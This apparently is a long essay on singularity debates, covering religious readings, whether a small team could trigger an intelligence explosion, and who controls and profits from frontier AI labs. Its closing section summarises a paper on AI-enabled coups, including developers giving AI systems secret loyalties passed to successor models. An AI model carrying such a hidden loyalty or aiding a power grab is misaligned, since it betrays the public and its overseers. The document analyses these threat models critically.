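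The National Catholic Reporter describes Silicon Valley's talk about AI as increasingly religious, with predictions that range from the destruction of humanity to a merger with machines. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, uses Geraci's work to interpret these hopes as the belief that the world is broken, the body must die and the mind is trapped in matter, but that technology will put all of this right. Both sources rely on public statements, which may not show what the speakers believe. A chief executive who speaks of salvation, for example, may be sincere or may be trying to appeal to investors.

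### Origins, truth and dates

The best-known complaint about the religious reading is Yudkowsky's. In his 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he mockingly added a fourth meaning of "singularity" to his three schools and called it "Apocalyptism". He attributed it to people who read a blog post about a newspaper article, miss all three theses, and conclude that some nerds expect something huge and unspecified to happen and that this is "geek religion". Yudkowsky thought a school of thought needed premises and conclusions, and Apocalyptism had neither. His complaint is fair to careless journalists, but not to Geraci and Proudfoot, who read the texts closely. People who had read about the Techno-Rapture in 1998 also had reason to think of religion.

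A stronger reply is that a belief's origin does not determine whether it is true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". Some scientists distrusted the theory because it sounded like Genesis, but later observations supported a hot, dense beginning. Proudfoot accepts the general point, noting that a psychological explanation of belief in the Singularity does not refute the hypothesis, just as a psychological explanation of religious belief does not refute the claims of religion.

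Fear of death could explain some scepticism as well as belief in uploading. Broderick was amazed at how many people rejected living indefinitely because they thought life would lose its sweetness without death. He suspected that they were consoling themselves for something they thought they could not escape.

Still, a belief's origin can affect how much weight other people should give it. If people would expect a singularity whatever the evidence, their confidence gives others almost no reason to expect one, however many of them there are. This doesn't make their arguments any better or worse. So a reader who accepts everything Geraci says should pay less attention to how many people believe in the singularity, but still has to find out whether Chalmers's premises are true.

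Geraci gives different reasons for doubt in *Engineering Prophecies*: prophetic books have a poor record of producing the outcomes they foretell, and better email or robot navigation is a long way from godlike machines. The poor record is a good reason to start out sceptical. The second point is weaker now, because AI systems can do much more than sort email and guide robots.

Dated forecasts can be checked whatever inspired them. *Machines of Loving Grace* gives several.

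| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Good, 1962: a computer that can design a better one, probably by 1978 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 1990: a computer wins at chess against the best human by 2000 | Right (1997) |
| Kurzweil, 1999: military drones are commonplace by 2009 | Right |
| Kurzweil, 2009: technology can restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024 | Apparently wrong |
| Kurzweil: AI can do everything any human can do by 2029 | Open |
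| Kurzweil, 2024: people who take care gain a year of life expectancy for every year that passes by 2029 | Open |

In 2010 Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86%, while some independent estimates were much lower. The table has too few forecasts to show which estimate is right. But Kurzweil's two successes are about machines, and his failure is about escaping old age, where wishful thinking would be most likely to mislead him. He responded to that failure with another promise about ageing, this time for 2029. Religious groups have often set a new date when an old one passed, though engineers also do this when a project is late.

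A forecast with a date can at least be shown to be wrong. The Panacea Society, an English religious community founded in 1919, believed that a sealed box of prophecies contained the secret of eternal peace. As Geraci and Robinson recount, its members asked the bishops of England to gather and open the box, but the bishops ignored them, and it is still closed.

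## Whether a small group could start it

Writers disagree about how many people it would take to bring about a singularity.

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that "most of humanity won't take part". He thought a few people might move beyond the view of the rest, but he expected them to meet resistance. In mathematics, a small resistive term, such as friction, can stop a quantity from growing to infinity. Benford expected glitches and failures of power or support to limit the few in a similar way. They would also have to get the necessities of life among people who envied them, so they could command physical power only by dealing with everyone else.

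Vinge disagreed with this last point because he thought superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people who stayed behind. The physicist Nielsen (1998), in *Singularity*, quoted Benford's comment in full and found its main claim questionable. He wrote that a superintelligence might get round the obstacles and that an interruption might only be temporary. But he took from Benford the useful idea that an individual and a large group may go through a singularity on quite different timescales, and that each timescale needs its own argument.

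Anders Sandberg asked how small a "minimal group" could be and still keep developing technology indefinitely. As knowledge grows, nobody can keep up with all of it, so people specialize. New technology often combines several fields, and the number of combinations grows faster than the number of fields. Ten fields make 45 pairs, while a hundred make 4,950. A project may therefore need experts from many areas, and a small group that lacks some of them will struggle to get far ahead in everything. If it hired the missing experts, it would no longer be small. Sandberg guessed that the minimal group's size was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

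Later estimates are mostly about maintaining present technology, which should take fewer people than improving it. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes the novelist Charles Stross, who put the number between 100 million and one billion. He thought civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* (2025) gets an upper bound from history. In the second half of the twentieth century, the rich countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy requires, apart from some raw materials, and had fewer than a billion people until 1980. Even simple technology needs a minimum population. Sandberg's *homo sapiens as endangered species* (2011) mentions evidence from Oceania that small island populations could not maintain neolithic tools.

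These figures apply to a group that has to make everything for itself. A company with ten employees can buy computers and electricity and hire a lawyer for an afternoon. So a team much smaller than a minimal group could start a singularity if other people kept supplying it until machines could do the suppliers' work. Vinge's reply to Sandberg suggests that one sign of this would be an end to the shortage of scientists and engineers at the most effective research organizations. It is harder to say whether a small team could pull ahead of its suppliers.

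### The company that improves its own tools

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, and it plans to do the following:

1. Its staff use the tools to make better versions of the same tools.
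2. They use the better versions to make still better ones, and keep the main improvements secret.
3. When the company's costs have fallen far below everyone else's, it enters most industries and dominates them.

Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. He pointed out that tools have always helped people improve other tools, but that a burst of mutual improvement usually runs out quickly. Only a few such bursts had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

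Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who wanted computers to augment human intellect and whose team used its own inventions to develop more of them. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. It saw earlier than almost anyone what computers could do for the people who build them, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

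Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have left the world behind, but he explained the failure differently. In his view, Engelbart overestimated how much of people's thinking a computer could help with. Suppose a designer expects a word processor to make writers 20% more productive, but has overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain is 2%, because the writer's brain still has to come up with the sentences. Such a gain also does little to help anyone design the next tool. Yudkowsky compared it to running a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer, on its own code, which may make the compiler 50% faster, but only once.

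Yudkowsky's other explanation was that Engelbart's team depended on outsiders. If a company produces only 1% of the progress it uses, and it makes its own researchers 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by just 0.5%, which is too little to notice. To pull ahead, the company would have to do the outside engineers' work itself. He thought a tool could make this possible only if the tool was itself a mind, able to take over more and more of the rest of the world's thinking.

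He illustrated the effect with emulated researchers who run ten thousand times faster than people. At that speed, a fifty-minute lead gives them nearly a year of thinking time. If one country found a way to make its emulations 50% faster and used its lead to find two more improvements of the same size, they would run 3.4 times as fast as before. In this scenario, nanotechnology can rebuild any machine at once. Today, as Yudkowsky noted, a 50% improvement in a laboratory computer chip is only a news item, because somebody has to build a new factory before anyone can use it.

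Hanson answered with excerpts from his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky". He argued that futurists tend to imagine people and machines as far more self-sufficient than they are likely to be, perhaps because humans evolved in small tribes that made most things for themselves. For a singularity to start in one small group, progress in the group's field must depend only on advances in that field, which a few researchers can keep producing, and that progress must be enough to let the group take over the world. Hanson doubted both conditions. He conceded that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but noted that small groups that trade do too, and are much further ahead.

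Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky thought automation had to happen all at once. Yudkowsky found it very plausible that manufacturing would need fewer and fewer operators until, in some cases, it needed none. He also said that automating one step brings only a marginal improvement while people still perform the others, because the whole process has to wait for them. This supports Hanson's position as long as an AI project relies on outsiders for anything important, and Yudkowsky's once the last human step is gone, if that happens in one place before anywhere else.

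Whether one group could reach the Singularity first depends partly on how secrets spread. Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the leader gets ahead of its competitors. The lead is wide when success depends on a few crucial design choices, and narrow when competitors share standards, need one another's products or can easily learn what the others are doing. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He expected AI projects to trade few improvements because their designs would have little in common. That prediction has held up less well, since the leading companies now build most of their systems on the same kind of neural network, the transformer.

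### A missing idea about the brain

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, restated the case for a small team without assuming self-improving tools or a large company. He does not expect language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, ever to become superintelligent. He thinks people will instead discover a different learning method, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" like the one he believes the human cortex uses. His evidence that such a method exists is that the human brain grows from a rather small genome, and that people with the same brain design invented both farming and rockets.

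Byrnes's estimates are extreme. He expects that once the new method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take at most about 30 person-years of research, or three years' work for ten people. This step might take two years or almost no time. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level system, so tens of thousands of groups worldwide could afford to build one. The AI could speed up the last part by doing research on itself, but Byrnes thinks the jump to superintelligence would be sudden even without this.

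Byrnes's argument from the brain is good evidence that a general learner is possible, but weak evidence that it would fit on a graphics card. One reader replied that the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, they would need 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card, although an efficient program might not need to store them all. Byrnes also has to explain why nobody has already found such a valuable idea. He admits that such discoveries are rare. His examples include Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases, but thousands of well-paid people weren't looking for either.

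Even if Byrnes is right, the small team would be finishing other people's work. He expects it to make quick progress partly because its members could consult some 100,000 published papers on the brain. Those papers come from a very large number of researchers, most of whom would not know they were contributing to the project. A few people could control the project even though nearly everything they knew came from others.

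### Where people drop out of the equation

Byrnes's jump depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, whereas the usual argument for an intelligence explosion is about AI systems taking over research that people already do. A short equation shows why the number of people could stop mattering.

Let *A* be the performance of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed set of chips. Let *R* be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far, and let *C* be a constant. Then

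A = C R^r

The exponent *r* measures the returns to research. Each time total effort doubles, performance doubles *r* times, so researchers have to multiply total effort by 2^(1/r) to double performance once.

Suppose first that a fixed number of people, *N*, do the research:

dR/dt = N

Total effort then grows by the same amount every year, and each doubling of performance takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.2, that is 78% longer. Progress slows for any value of *r* unless the group keeps hiring.

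Now suppose that AI does all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers. With *k* as another constant,

dR/dt = k A

The next doubling still requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the research now gets done twice as fast. So the next doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the last. *N* has disappeared from the equation. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends only on whether *r* is greater or less than 1.

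With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. If the first takes one unit of time, the second takes 0.89, the third 0.79 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 9.2 units. So if the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many fit into a little over four and a half years. With *r* at 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

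The table shows how long ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) would take in each case if the first takes six months.

| Returns to research (r) | A fixed number of people do the research | AI does the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 5,900 years | About 27 years |
| 1 | About 510 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | About 210 years | About 3 years |

The figures for people look absurd because real research communities have avoided such delays by growing quickly. The figures also show that automation could change a great deal without causing an explosion. In the first row, replacing people with AI cuts the time from thousands of years to 27, but each doubling is still slower than the last.

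The runaway case works like the population equation that von Foerster and Kremer studied, with software in place of births, and it can happen with very few people. After full automation, two laboratories with the same software and chips would follow the same path, even if one employed ten people and the other ten thousand. The larger one would probably reach full automation sooner, since people have to do the research until then.

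### Chips and experiments

The second equation leaves out everything research needs besides thinking. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If the number of chips stays the same, better software may not speed up research in full proportion. A simple way to allow for this is to write

dR/dt = k A^a

where *a* lies between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0.6, doubling the software's performance makes research only about 52% faster. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if *r* multiplied by *a* is more than 1. With *r* at 1.2, *a* has to be above 0.83. At 0.6, each doubling takes about 18% longer than the one before, and what looked like an explosion dies down.

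The limit could also be stricter. Suppose waiting for experiments takes a tenth of research time and nobody can shorten the wait. Even if AI did the other nine-tenths instantly, research would go only ten times faster.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines several shortages that could weaken the loop in this way. AI systems might help with only some parts of research, for example because they lack taste in choosing what to work on, so people would remain a bottleneck. Researchers might run short of computing power for experiments, training or running the artificial researchers. They might also run short of good data, although the paper cites work suggesting that most progress in algorithms has made data go further.

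How much any of these would matter depends on whether researchers can replace one input with another. With more thinking, they could plan experiments more carefully, or test ideas on small models before trying them on large ones. But if a method works only at full scale, they would have to test it at full scale, however carefully they planned. A small group with clever software and few chips would then be much worse off than the equation for AI research implies.

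### Three types of explosion

A group that runs short of chips could try to get better ones or more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, separates three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better AI programs. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials, build the factories and make the chips. Forethought expects people to automate software first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have the necessary data, and chip production last, because it needs advanced robots.

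The loops build on one another, which gives three types of explosion. The probabilities in the table are Forethought's rough estimates of the chance that progress would speed up after full automation, ignoring obstacles such as regulation and war. Effective compute means computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

| Type of explosion | Whose work AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
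|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | AI researchers | Training new models: months | About 50% | About 10^12 times |
| Software and chip technology | Chip researchers as well | Putting new designs into production: many months | About 75% | About 10^18 times |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Everyone who builds or runs chip factories as well | Building factories: years | About 90% | About 10^23 times, using energy available on Earth |

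The size of the group needed also differs from row to row. A software explosion could happen inside one company that owned enough chips. The second type would need chip designers and manufacturers in several countries, and the third would need much of heavy industry. So the kind of explosion a small group could cause by itself is the one Forethought considers least likely to accelerate. The kind that is almost sure to accelerate needs the most participants at the start, even if robots eventually replace them.

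For software, Forethought researchers Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated in 2025 that *r* is about 1.2 for thinking alone, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The research institute Epoch AI found values from 0.8 to 3.5 in several areas of AI. Each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last if *r* is 0.4, but about 39% less time if it is 3.6. The estimate of 1.2 therefore shows little more than that acceleration is about as likely as not.

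Training time could also slow the doublings in the infinite series. With *r* at 1.2, the time for a doubling halves after every six doublings. If the first takes six months, the seventh takes three, which is how long Forethought says it takes to train a leading model. The fortieth, near Forethought's limit for software, would take about two days. To keep up that pace, the researchers would have to fit many improvements into each training run, shorten the runs, or use methods that improve a model after its main training, which take much less time. Without such methods, the rate of progress would level off long before software reached its physical limits.

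Forethought describes a "bumpy" scenario in which software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, with a second surge later as AI takes over work on chips. In its gradual scenario, the feedback loops in software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress, so acceleration begins only after robots start to build factories. In either scenario, a small group might start the process but be unable to finish it.

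### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has collected the main reasons to doubt that self-improvement would keep accelerating. One is that good ideas become harder to find. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is the usual example. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Hanson had already written in 1998 that computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design problems had become harder too.

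The evidence is sound, but it does not rule out an explosion. Over the four decades or so that Bloom's team studied, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. That makes *r* about 5. Forethought gives the same figure for the computing power that a dollar buys. Ideas for better chips became much harder to find, but performance still rose far faster than effort. Thorstad's objection is stronger for software, where the best estimate of *r* is only slightly above 1, so a modest decline in *r* as researchers used up the easy improvements would end the acceleration.

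Thorstad also argues that the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and that chips cannot keep shrinking forever. Experiments are a serious case of the first problem, as the exponent *a* shows. An AI could work on whatever was slowing it down, but it could not speed up a test that simply takes time. The second problem is less pressing because, although physical limits rule out infinitely many doublings, a singularity does not need that many. If Forethought is even roughly right, software could become billions of times more efficient before reaching those limits.

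Another objection is that intelligence may not keep pace with computing power. Thorstad points to evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains at tasks such as chess. So even if software efficiency exploded, intelligence might rise only slowly. Chalmers similarly concedes that the argument would almost certainly fail on a logarithmic scale.

How much this matters depends on how much more research a system can do with each extra point on the scale. Suppose that every tenfold increase in efficiency adds one point, and every point doubles the amount of research a system can do. Research output would then grow only as *A* to the power 0.3, and *r* would have to be above 3.3 for progress to accelerate. Defenders of the explosion can reply that doubling efficiency also lets them run twice as many copies of the same system, whatever happens to its test scores.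 The equation relies on these copies to make research output grow in proportion to *A*. But this reply brings back Max More's worry that a million copies of one mind may all lack the same idea. It works only if the extra copies are almost as useful as extra people with different training and backgrounds.

Finally, Thorstad thinks that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs correspondingly strong evidence. That is fair, and estimates of *r* that run from 0.4 to 3.6 are not strong evidence. But they are no better grounds for confidence that an explosion will *not* happen.

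### AI research by AI in 2026

The equation for AI research describes full automation, but people still do much of the work. Partial automation brings a much smaller speed-up. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only a third faster. If AI did 90%, it would go ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration would therefore come when people had only a few tasks left, and a company could automate a large share of its research before seeing much of the speed-up.

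Cunningham, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, and his co-authors try to measure the strength of the whole loop using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one of its inputs rises by 1%. Better software affects the pace of further improvement directly, by making the next improvement easier or harder to find, and indirectly, by making the AI systems that help with the research more capable. Progress accelerates by itself if the elasticities for these two effects add up to more than 1.

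This is a more general version of the test for *r*. In the simple equation, the direct effect is 1 − 1/r, and the indirect effect is 1 if AI does all the research. The total is then about 1.17 when *r* is 1.2 and about 0.57 when *r* is 0.7. The direct effect alone is always below 1, which is why a fixed number of people cannot maintain the pace. While people still do part of the work, the indirect effect is usually below 1 too.

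Cunningham and colleagues apply the test to present conditions, measuring AI capabilities with an index from Epoch AI. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a figure of about 9% since companies introduced coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test programs on their own. Compounded over ten points, 9% makes research 2.4 times as productive, while 15% makes it four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, but that one could begin in the near future because the figure has been rising lately.

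Cunningham's team says its calculation is rough. It relies on reports from engineers, who may misjudge how much faster they work, and on an index whose points may not all mean the same thing. AI companies could improve it by publishing what share of their technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending among people, data and computing power. The calculation does not contradict Forethought's 50%, which is about what would happen after full automation rather than what is happening now. It does show that Good was wrong to think an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion, because a company could automate all of its research and still see progress slow down if the returns were too low.

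Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding ways to make AI training more efficient, from broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. A laboratory's systems might become very good at improving their own scores in AI research without becoming much better at medicine or management. A small group would then have started a kind of intelligence explosion, but human affairs could go on much as before.

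Recent progress in software may also depend more on hardware than it seems. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. But the researchers who achieved this had more computing power each year, and progress in algorithms has historically depended on such growth. If that remains true, a company whose AI did all its research might still have to wait for chips, electricity and money from others.

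## What the small technical elite does and to whom it answers

A small group might start a singularity even if millions of others supply it. Complaints about such a group usually combine three claims: few people do the decisive technical work, few decide whether and how to do it, and few gain from it. Each could be true without the others. A dozen engineers could build a machine on the orders of an elected government, which then shares the proceeds with everyone. Or thousands could build a machine that only its owners control.

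Vinge wrote about two different elites in 1993. One is the "steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity" that he expected to go on doing productive work. Its members have jobs that machines can't do yet, which doesn't require any special power. If the trend continues, they will lose those jobs too.

His fear that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite" is about power. He added that the deadly rivalry humans inherited from evolution might be unnecessary today, when losers copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. But this arrangement works only if the winners have a use for the losers. Elsewhere in the essay, he repeats the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler's suggestion that governments with powerful enough technology might "simply decide that they no longer need citizens".

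Nobody has yet amplified human intelligence in the way Vinge feared. The people who build AI have ordinary brains, but they could gain a similar advantage by keeping the most capable systems for themselves.

### What early Singularitarians thought of everyone else

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky mainly wanted to reach people who already liked technology. He planned to explain the whole idea to Internet tycoons and programmers. He treated most other people as a possible source of trouble, from chief executives and Greenpeace to truck drivers who had lost their jobs. He thought the easiest and safest path required rich supporters in Silicon Valley and no interference from politicians. If the project could reach the Singularity without becoming a "public policy" issue, he wrote, "I think maybe we should".

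He doubted that this would be possible, because the idea was so powerful that somebody else would spread it if he didn't. He therefore considered the ethics of leaving out "the average guy" "somewhat moot". This is a weak answer, since people can find out about a project without having a say in it. He did think that an introductory article could leave out alarming details but shouldn't contain anything its author disbelieved, and that readers who went on to the full story shouldn't feel deceived.

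Yudkowsky also asked who should decide the goals of the final AI. He joked, "Well, me, of course," then proposed whoever knew the most about the system. He thought these were engineering questions, and that neither the Singularity Institute's board nor "a planetary plebiscite" should settle them. He distrusted power in general, including his own. As a safeguard, he wanted to make it easy for engineers to leave. The code would be open, the institute would publish its accounts, and contracts would let the staff resign together and start again elsewhere.

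This arrangement protects engineers from their board but doesn't protect people outside the project from the engineers. It also treats the choice of a machine's goals as a technical question. An engineer may be the best judge of whether a machine will pursue a given goal, but can't tell from that expertise which goals other people would want it to pursue.

Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* limited self-interest through the principle of Globalism, which required Singularitarians to be willing to share whatever fate they expected for most of humanity. Someone who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else "out in the cold" might bring about a Singularity but would not be a Singularitarian. In the same way, he argued, a person who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian. The principle didn't demand altruism. People could join because they wanted to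 become gods, as long as they believed that everyone else could too. They could even expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity, as long as they expected to die with the rest.

Globalism therefore covers who gains but doesn't settle who decides. A few people may be willing to share a risk, but that doesn't give them permission to impose it on everyone else. Yudkowsky doubted that private gain was possible, because he thought forces of this size would affect all humans alike, "like a tidal wave washing across a pond". That may be true of a machine that takes no notice of people, but it is false of one that follows its owner's instructions.

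Another of Yudkowsky's principles, Nonsuppression, was that no one should use coercion to stop the development of a technology. Following it would take away the public's main way to refuse a technology, which is a government ban. He has since changed his mind and now asks governments to stop the race to superintelligence.

By 2011 the Singularity Institute defined its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, but it looked for researchers in a very small part of society. It planned to recruit at the Math Olympiad and programming contests. If donations rose by $500,000, it would also run a summer programme for young people with results such as a top-50 place in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. It promised audited accounts and five independent board members, reforms that made it more accountable, mostly to its donors.

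### How many people do the work

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is about one in every 1.5 million people alive, and some two hundred times the couple of dozen staff that Yudkowsky once thought might be enough. The figure covers the whole company, so fewer people design and train the models. Some technical staff work on other companies' problems. Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers* reports an estimate that Anthropic and OpenAI together have 800 engineers placed with their customers.

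The suppliers employ many more people. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, had about 36,000 employees at the start of 2025. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which manufactures those chips, had about 84,000 at the end of 2024, sixteen times as many as Anthropic has now. Neither company works only for AI laboratories. The wider workforce also includes construction crews, power companies, the makers of chip-making machines, and the data workers who write and grade examples to train AI systems. Nobody has a reliable total, partly because data companies hire many people by the task.

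Anthropic's spending also shows how much it relies on others. EconoTimes reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $3.2 billion on personnel. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts the cost per employee above $100,000 a month. The company has committed far more to computing power, roughly $800 billion according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That would pay its staff for about 127 years at the early 2026 rate. Most of it will go to chips, buildings and electricity that other people produce.

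Few people design the most capable models. Many more do work that the models depend on, but this gives them little control. A technician in a chip factory can't choose what the chips will be used to train, and the employer can usually replace anyone who resigns in protest. Supplying companies and their governments have more influence, because they can refuse or restrict sales. The United States, for example, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

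Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was coming, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories. He expected AI that could do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027, and superintelligence soon after.

Aschenbrenner's estimate was far too low as a count of everyone who had heard these ideas. LessWrong, where people had discussed the intelligence explosion for years, already had over 100,000 visitors a month in 2011, according to the Singularity Institute. The estimate is more plausible if it includes only people who had seen the newest systems and took the trend seriously. But it's hard to test, because "understanding" what was coming largely meant agreeing with his forecast, which excluded well-informed people who disagreed.

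Aschenbrenner thought a few hundred people had grasped the idea. His date has not arrived, but the expectation is no longer confined to insiders. According to Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 presents "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan. The prospectus was available to anyone thinking of buying the company's shares, and far more people now know about the plan than have any influence over it.

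### Who decides

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public in November. The filing led to unusually detailed reports on who controls a frontier laboratory, a company that trains the most capable models of its time. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Anthropic has five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Share in profits |
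|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | Generally none | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The founders will outvote public investors no matter how many Class A shares those investors buy. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and that the trust is meant to have five independent members. If simple majorities are enough, four founders could decide general shareholder questions and three trustees could choose most of the board.

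The trust is meant to stop the company from pursuing only profit, and its members have no financial interest in Anthropic. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, although it can replace directors until the board is willing to do so. But according to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. So the trust is a real check on a founder who has lost the staff's confidence, but a much weaker one if founders and staff agree.

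According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms after most of the founders have gone, which makes it harder for an outsider to take over quickly. The report concludes that Anthropic has insulated itself from investor pressure so that it can pursue what it considers best for humanity.

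This insulation could be valuable. Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or give up profitable opportunities to serve its public purpose, and ordinary shareholders might object. But freeing managers from investors doesn't make them answer to anyone else. The public elects neither the founders nor the trustees. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against the interests of the people its conduct affects. But those people can't sue if they think the directors have struck the wrong balance, because Delaware law reserves that right for shareholders with a large enough stake.

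Employees can have more power than the formal rules give them. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. This was very close to the threat Yudkowsky had wanted engineers to be able to make. But they used it against a board whose stated duty was to humanity rather than investors, so their power did nothing for people outside the company. Their power also depended on the company needing them, and a threat to resign will lose much of its force if AI takes over most of the research.

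Companies sometimes hold back voluntarily. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after deciding that the model did not meet safety standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. This is some evidence that a few people at the top can act responsibly. It also shows how much depends on them, because the company that wanted to sell the model also decided whether it was safe enough to release.

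Yet the leaders of each company have less choice than their share of the votes suggests. In Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. Each company's leaders can stop their own work but not their rivals', and they can all give this as a reason to continue. Vinge thought that competition made the Singularity unavoidable for much the same reason. So although few people decide what each laboratory does, perhaps nobody decides whether the race as a whole goes on.

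### Who gains

Each of Anthropic's seven founders held between 241 and 245 million Class A shares on 30 September 2026, including some stock options. At $83.37, the closing price Mint gives for the week after the company went public, each holding was worth about $20 billion and all seven together about $142 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* reports that the price rose 17% on the first day of trading. It then fell back to about where it began, so each founder gained and lost more than $3 billion on paper in about a week.

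Fortunes of this size can exist alongside large gains for everyone else. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American companies had kept only about 2% of the total value of their innovations since the Second World War, and that most of the rest had gone to customers through lower prices and better products. If AI follows that pattern, its owners could become extremely rich and still receive a small part of the benefit.

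One reason to be careful with this comparison is that customers may not have received much yet. Mint cites a July 2025 MIT report which found that 95% of companies had seen no return on their AI investments, although that finding is now old for a fast-moving field. The laboratories are sending engineers to their customers partly because AI is hard to put to use.

The other, more serious reason is that most people in Nordhaus's period had wages to buy the cheaper products, because companies still needed their work. If AI could do nearly every job, lower prices would do little to help people with no income. The gains might then go mainly to people who own AI companies, chips, land or energy, unless governments taxed those gains and shared out the money. Selling shares to the public spreads ownership somewhat, but only among people who can afford to buy them.

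### Taking power without followers

Vinge's winners absorbed the losers because they could make use of them. In *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) consider what might happen if that need disappeared. They argue that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country:

1. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally has always needed help from many people, such as soldiers, officials and technicians.
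2. These people can refuse, and leaders know it, so the need for their help protects everyone else.
3. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work.
4. An AI system refuses only if its developers have made it do so, and the people in control of it may be able to remove that refusal.
5. A small group could therefore act without the help that it would once have needed.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. A developer could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which those systems might pass on to the successors they help design. Or the leaders of one project could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, break into computers and develop weapons.

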